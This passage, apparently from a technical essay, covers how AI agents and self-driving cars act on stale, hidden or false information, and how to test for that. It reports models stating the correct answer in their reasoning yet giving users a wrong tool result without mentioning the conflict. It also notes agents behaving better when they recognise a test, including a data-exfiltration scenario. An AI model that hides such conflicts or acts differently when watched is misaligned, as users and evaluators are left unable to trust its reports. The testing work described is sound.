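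The team tested 14 combinations of a model and an agent program, running each case five times. The agents followed the false claim in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83.3%. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, did so in 55.3% of runs, and the worst in 96.4%. The best combination never followed the false claim when deciding on a database migration, but always did when choosing a login library. In one migration run, it read a downloaded script, recognised that running it would overwrite the decision, and checked the current records first.

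These are stress tests. The team designed later cases using the results of earlier runs, so the percentages don't measure how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary work.

Sheng and colleagues also inspected four open-source agent programs. All four could block a command until someone approved it, but none could force the agent to verify a claim before relying on it. Only two had even partial support for checking whether evidence was recent. A person who approves a command may not know that the agent based it on an old note.

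Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered what tools returned to 14 models. In web search results, the researchers replaced the right answer with a related wrong one, often one that had once been correct, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. The models repeated the wrong answer in 68.0% of cases, and in 56.4% of cases on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

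Some of this trust is reasonable because a model's own knowledge goes out of date, and an agent that rejected every surprising search result would make more errors about recent events. This justification is weaker for arithmetic. GPT-5.4 mini solved 93% of the calculations unaided, but accepted a corrupted result on about half of those it could solve.

In their written reasoning, the models sometimes questioned a tool's result and even stated the correct answer, but they still gave users the wrong one and rarely mentioned the conflict. Telling the models to verify results reduced errors with all three kinds of tool the team tested, and largely preserved accuracy when the tools were right.

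In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents that received persistently false feedback from a tool did worse than agents that received none and had to rely on what they already knew. The misled agents partly recovered if accurate feedback arrived later.

### A rule for when to ask

Conformal prediction turns uncertain scores into a rule for asking. *KnowNo*, the system in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), applied it to robots that use a language model to plan from spoken or written instructions. The developer first chooses an acceptable error rate, say 10%, and then:

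1. collects example tasks with known right actions, and records the probability that the model gives to the right action in each;
2. ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and picks a cut-off near the bottom. With 19 examples and a 10% error rate, it is number (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18 on the list;
3. has the robot form a set, in each new situation, of every action whose probability reaches the cut-off;
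4. lets the robot act if the set holds one action, and has it ask a person if the set holds more.

On average, the set will include the right action at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the examples show how low the probability of a right action can be. The method also keeps the sets small, so the robot doesn't ask for help more than it needs to.

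In this example, the cut-off is 0.25 and the user, who wants the blue cup, asks for "the cup".

| What the robot's camera shows | Model's probabilities | Actions in the set | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the blue cup, with no other cup in the room | Blue 0.95 | Blue | Brings the right cup |
| A red and a blue cup | Red 0.55, blue 0.41 | Red and blue | Asks which one |
| A red cup, with the blue one hidden behind a box | Red 0.95 | Red | Brings the wrong cup without asking |

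The guarantee allows for such failures, but only as often as they occurred in the examples. It assumes that new situations come from the same mix as the examples, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Suppose something relevant was hidden in 5% of the examples, and the robot's sets missed the right action in all of those and in 5% of the rest, or just under 10% overall. If the robot then moves to a crowded kitchen where something relevant is hidden in 30% of tasks, its sets will miss the right action about a third of the time, and its scores won't show that anything has changed.

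Even under the original conditions, the 90% is an average over easy and hard cases, and the set left out the right action in every case with a hidden object. A developer can calibrate separately for tasks with a blocked view. Right actions had very low probabilities in the hidden-object cases, so the cut-off would be very low and the robot would nearly always ask. But the robot must recognise when its view is blocked, and a software agent would need its program to supply the age of each reading.

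### The bus seen from a side street

Being able to ask for help also doesn't prevent errors if the car never asks or if the answer is wrong. Both have happened when Waymo cars encountered school buses. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign on its left side) extended.

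On 22 September 2025, a Waymo with nobody inside approached the right side of a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its whole left side, passing children getting off and the extended stop arm. Waymo said the car had approached "from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible" (The Washington Times, 2025).

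If the car's view of the lights was blocked, its failure to detect them flashing was not evidence that they were off. Most school buses that stop in the road are probably loading or unloading, so the car had good reason to wait or ask for help. A blocked view would explain only the start of the manoeuvre, because the car later drove past the side with the stop arm. Waymo's statement doesn't cover what the car's sensors detected there.

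Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a different fault, in which cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes moved off because the software judged that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo traced this to a change in how the software predicted other road users' intentions. It dated the first known case to the day of the Atlanta incident but didn't name the city, and it described the car as slowing to 5 mph rather than stopping.

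A car with this fault may correctly identify a school bus with high confidence and still drive on, because the error is in how it determines what it must do for the bus. A confidence score for detecting the flashing lights would not reveal that error. Waymo changed the software to prioritize staying stopped for an active school bus, and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

### The wrong answer in Austin

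NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a Waymo that stopped and requested help. On the morning of 12 January 2026, in clear weather, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo, coming the other way with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop.

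Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. A fourth vehicle passed, and a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind it followed, but nobody was hit.

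Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing vehicles had prompted the question, but the NTSB account gives only the order of events. If the car treated those vehicles as evidence that the signals were off, that evidence was misleading, because their drivers were also passing a bus with its signals on.

The belief update shows how much weight the answer deserved. Suppose the car was 90% sure that the signals were active, and that remote workers give the wrong answer to such questions 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

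$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.16$$

If passing an active bus is a hundred times worse than waiting needlessly, the car should stay put whenever the probability that the bus is active exceeds about 1%. Even if a worker is right 98% of the time, a single "No" from that worker would not justify moving. A second "No" from a worker who judged the scene independently would lower the probability to about 0.4%. If both workers relied on the same poor image, the second answer would add almost nothing.

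### What a help channel needs

The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker answered "No". The worker may have had a poor view, seen an old image, or made a mistake. A remote worker needs a live view that includes the bus's lights and stop arms, and needs to see the time of each image. The scene can also change between the answer and the car's next movement, which is another check-to-use gap. An answer should therefore expire after a few seconds.

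The worker also needs the car's evidence. If the software has detected a stop arm, the request should show the arm's location and the software's confidence in the detection. The worker would then have to reject a specific detection instead of judging an unfamiliar scene unaided. But a worker who sees the car's detection may simply agree with it, so a second worker could judge the raw video without it.

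The question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. Separate questions, each with "can't tell" as a possible answer, would show whether the worker disputes the car's identification of the bus or its reading of the signals.

When the car's evidence conflicts with the worker's answer, the car should keep to the safer action until new evidence resolves the conflict. At a school bus, for example, it can wait until the stop arms fold away. It should do the same while it waits for an answer, because the remote operators in the Cruise crash connected only after the car had begun to drag the pedestrian. Staying still isn't always safer, though, so a car that stops on a railway crossing to wait for advice needs a different default.

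### Whether the school-bus problem is fixed

The Austin car passed the bus almost two months after Waymo finished its update. The update dealt with cars that moved off to get out of the way, and would not have corrected a wrong answer from a remote worker. Austin's school district told Education Week (2026) that violations continued after the recall. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the cars obeyed the law, but Waymo refused, according to Shepardson.

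In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman argues that companies need criteria for suspending a fleet that repeatedly breaks a traffic law. He adds that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. These measures don't require each car to detect its own mistake.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and citations depend on someone recording the violation.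 Koopman notes that Austin's buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on people witnessing the violations.

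## Testing an agent under hidden and changing conditions

A repair such as the school-bus update is hard to judge from road records because no two encounters are alike. A controlled test can show more by changing one fact and keeping everything else the same.

### Changing one fact at a time

The same procedure works for a car, a robot arm or a software agent:

1. Run the task normally and record what the agent receives and does. Keep the task only if the agent completes it correctly.
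2. Pick one fact the agent relies on, and a moment between its reading of that fact and its action.
3. Run the task again from the same starting point. At the chosen moment, hide the fact, delay it or change it.
4. Find the first point where the two runs differ, and check whether the agent did the right thing.

To test the storage agent, the tester would switch the backup destination to disk B just after the agent had read the settings file. To test the car, the tester would repeat the street scene with a van in front of the pedestrian.

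In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested software agents with a program that records every tool response in a normal run, then replays the responses with only one altered. In one of their 120 scenarios, a user asks for India's current population, and the program replaces the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census count of 1.21 billion. The altered response still showed the year, but three of the five agent set-ups presented the old figure as current. On average, the set-ups passed half of the ten stale-data scenarios.

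The program can also repeat the same fault with a fix in place. Retrying failed calls raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from three to ten out of ten. None of the fixes raised its score on stale data above about four, probably because only an error triggers a retry, and stale data doesn't cause one. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* describes a 2026 tool that can simulate delays by pausing a tool call without changing the agent's workflow.

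### Four measures

Two of the measures come from the altered runs and two from the normal ones:

- how often the agent acts on the old fact;
- how often it notices the change, and whether it does so before acting;
- how often it stops, brakes or asks for help in a normal run, when it had no cause to;
- how much time, computing and human attention its checks use in a normal run.

The invented results below are for three storage agents, each with 100 altered and 100 normal runs.

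| Agent | Acts on the old fact | Notices before acting | Stops without cause | Extra time in a normal run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 70% | 28% | 1% | None |
| Asks a person before almost every deletion | 2% | 6% | 96% | 10 minutes |
| Rereads the settings before deleting | 4% | 94% | 3% | 3 seconds |

The second agent has the best score in the first column, but it noticed only 6% of the changes and stopped in nearly every run, whether or not the settings had changed. If the settings change during one task in a hundred, then over 10,000 tasks the second agent would make two wrong deletions and 9,504 needless stops, while the third would make four wrong deletions and 297 needless stops.

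AgentCheck confirms a fix by repeating the fault, so a fix that made the agent doubt every figure could pass the stale-data test. The developer should also run the fixed agent with no fault to check that it still uses correct data.

Noticing needs a time attached to it, as He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, showed with simulated airline and shop tasks. They ran a fault only on tasks that the agent had first completed without one. In one test, a tool reported that it had changed a flight reservation when it had not. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs:

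| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs that relied on the false report |
|---|---|
| Before relying on the report | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

Forcing the agent to reread before its next step could help in the last two rows. It would do little for the 17 runs in the first row, where the agent already had the evidence and in 14 of them still stood by the false report at the end. In 26 of the 27 runs in the second row, the agent dropped the false claim by the end, but it might already have misinformed the customer.

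In another test, the researchers moved a return flight to a date before the outbound one. Both dates were in the same tool output, and the agents accepted the impossible date in all 149 runs.

### Choosing the moment

A change made at a random moment in a test will rarely fall between the agent's last check and its action, when it can do harm. Suppose a task takes ten minutes and this gap lasts 1.77 seconds, the average measured in the earlier experiment with fused tools. A random change then has a 0.3% chance of falling in the gap. Over 40 trials with one change in each, the chance of hitting the gap at least once is about 11%. If the agent passed all 40, it would probably be because no change had fallen in the gap.

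The tester should therefore tie the change to an event, such as the agent's last reading, rather than to a fixed time. Several such events are worth trying, because each tests a different safeguard.

| When the backup destination changes to disk B | What should happen | What a failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first reading | The agent leaves disk B alone | Trouble with the task itself |
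| Between the first reading and the last check | The check reveals the change | A missing check, or a result the agent ignored |
| Between the last check and the wipe | The wipe command fails | No condition check or shared lock |
| Never | The agent wipes disk B | Needless caution |

A tester of a self-driving car can vary when a pedestrian passes behind a van and how long she stays hidden. She should sometimes stay hidden longer than in any of the training data, since a trained memory can fail abruptly past that length.

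A test that forces a change at a bad moment measures how often the agent fails at such moments, which is much more often than in ordinary use. If the agent fails in half of these tests, and the timing is that bad in 0.15% of real actions, it will fail about seven or eight times in 10,000 real actions.

### Searching for the worst case

A tester who uses a hidden vehicle has to choose its position, speed, path and timing. There are too many combinations to try them all, so a search program can look for the most harmful one.

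Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri built such a program and ran it on eight recorded traffic scenes from Waymo (*Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, September 2026). The program first places possible road users in the areas the car cannot see, then uses earlier frames to rule some of them out, as planners that remember empty space do. Going back 20 frames instead of one reduced the number of possible hidden road users by 18.45% on average. The reduction ranged from about 5% to 35%, depending on how much the car's own movement had revealed.

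The program then looks for a hidden vehicle's path h that leaves the car worst off even after the car makes its best response r:

$$\min_{h}\;\max_{r}\; J(r, h)$$

J is a driving score that rewards progress and comfort and rules out any collision. An undisturbed drive scores 100. The inner step matters because a path that would cause a collision if the car kept to its planned route may be easy for the car to avoid. After each round, the car adopts its best response as the new plan, and the program searches for a path that lowers the score further.

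In six scenes, the program found a hidden vehicle that would have hit the car on its current plan, but in each case the car had a response that avoided the collision. The final scores in those scenes averaged 91.24, and the lowest was 84.71. In the other two scenes, the program found no colliding path within its search budget, though one may still exist.

In these results, "avoidable" means only that a safe route existed. The program chooses the car's response using the hidden vehicle's whole path, whereas a real car has to wait until the vehicle comes into view. To test a particular car, a developer would replace the program's ideal response with the car's own planner and give that planner only what the car's sensors could detect.

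### The child behind the parked cars

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, describes a standard test for a hidden pedestrian in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). A child-sized dummy comes out from behind two parked vehicles at 5 km/h, about the speed of the pedestrian in the van example. The smaller vehicle is nearest the dummy's path, with the larger one behind it. The test car approaches at between 10 and 60 km/h, by day and by night, timed so that without braking it would hit the dummy at one of three points across the car's front.

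The manufacturer first predicts how the car will perform at each combination of speed and impact point. The laboratory then runs five randomly chosen combinations by day and five by night, and scores the car on its speed at impact.

The laboratory can vary the dummy's speed, heading or starting distance to discourage manufacturers from tuning a car to the exact test. If the car does worse than predicted with a variation, the laboratory repeats the run without that variation. Together, the variations are worth only a tenth of the points for this scenario. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives the layouts, including one for a walking adult with a dark SUV parked beyond the adult's path.

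If a car slows by more than 35 km/h from a speed of 40 km/h or more, the protocol also requires the manufacturer to document that the car rarely brakes needlessly in real traffic. Euro NCAP may test this.

The laboratory brings the car up to the test speed before the child appears, so a good result doesn't show that 60 km/h was a sensible speed beside parked cars. Waymo's comparison for Santa Monica has the same limitation.

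### Hazards without a failed part

A car can hit a pedestrian hidden behind a van even when its sensors, computers and brakes all work as specified. The international standard for such hazards is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in a system's specification or limits to its performance. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts and software faults.

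An insufficiency does harm only when a triggering condition activates it. In the van example, the insufficiency is that the software treats an undetected pedestrian as absent, and the triggering condition is a van that blocks the view. Paired tests fit the standard well because ISO (2022) lists injecting potential triggering conditions as an example of testing. The standard also covers maps and remote assistance, so it would apply to an out-of-date road closure or a remote worker's wrong answer about a school bus.

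According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), the standard requires developers to identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and look for insufficiencies in the system and the conditions that trigger them. If the risk is too high, they change the design or restrict where the system may operate. Testing must cover known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates part of that search by turning conditions such as occlusion and clutter into simulated layouts and flagging those in which a robot breaks its safety limits.

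Under the standard, stopping without cause is also a hazard. In its worked example, the rate at which an emergency braking system brakes without cause must not exceed the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

The standard also requires monitoring after release. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can't foresee every situation, and that a company with a good safety culture must be able to ground its fleet when a serious assumption proves wrong.

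### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent's true failure rate is p. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials | Upper limit after no failures | Upper limit after one failure |
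|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

A perfect score on 40 questions, like Concord's, is therefore consistent with a true failure rate of about 7%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures, or 473 with one failure.

For driving, the same calculation uses distance. If human drivers caused one rear-end collision per million kilometres, an emergency braking system would have to cover about three million kilometres without braking needlessly to meet the standard's example criterion at 95% confidence. Any change to the software might mean restarting the test.

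The trials must also be independent. When Mazumder and Lia reran 36 scenarios with the same stored responses, each one passed or failed as it had before. Running each scenario ten times would have produced 360 results but no more evidence than the original 36. New trials need new files, streets, tasks and timings, drawn from the conditions the agent will meet.

Comparing two versions of an agent takes fewer runs if both face the same altered tasks. McNemar's test then compares them using only the tasks on which their results differ. Suppose 12 tasks fail only without a fix and 3 fail only with it. If the fix made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a fault-injection study of agents' tool actions, cites this test.

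### Simulated views and recognisable tests

In a simulation, unlike in a road test, the tester knows where every hidden person is. But simulated occlusion is usually too simple, so it can make people either harder or easier to see than they would be on a real road. Tan and colleagues treat each road user as a solid outline that blocks straight lines of sight. A real van has windows and a gap underneath, so a camera may catch a child's feet or shadow, while rain or low sun may hide a child whom the simulation counts as visible.

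Euro NCAP treats perception and decisions separately. Manufacturers may use simulation to predict how a car copes with a child who runs faster or starts closer, but they must supply data from real driving for rain, glare or a different arrangement of parked vehicles. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways of reducing road testing and found none that could fully replace it. A developer can at least repeat a sample of simulated scenes on a test track and compare when the car first detects the dummy in each.

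Software tests have a similar weakness, because small details of the test can change how careful an agent is. When He and colleagues removed a cue that led agents to look up the reservation again, the agents looked it up in 18 of 115 runs instead of 61, and relied on the false report in all 115 instead of 76. A test that includes such a cue will make an agent look safer than it would be in a workplace without one.

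An agent may also behave better because it recognises a test. One AgentCheck scenario tests whether the agent can be tricked into sending data to exfil.io. A capable model could easily find that address suspicious, because "exfil" is short for "exfiltration". Tests built from ordinary work, with real names and plausible data, are harder to recognise. Including many runs where nothing changes also helps, because an unusual request then doesn't always signal a trap.

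A developer can check whether an agent behaves differently in tests by comparing test runs with logs of everyday work. Suppose an agent rereads the settings before 95% of deletions in tests but before only 60% in ordinary use. If it fails whenever the settings have changed and it hasn't reread them, its failure rate after a change is 5% in tests and 40% in ordinary use.
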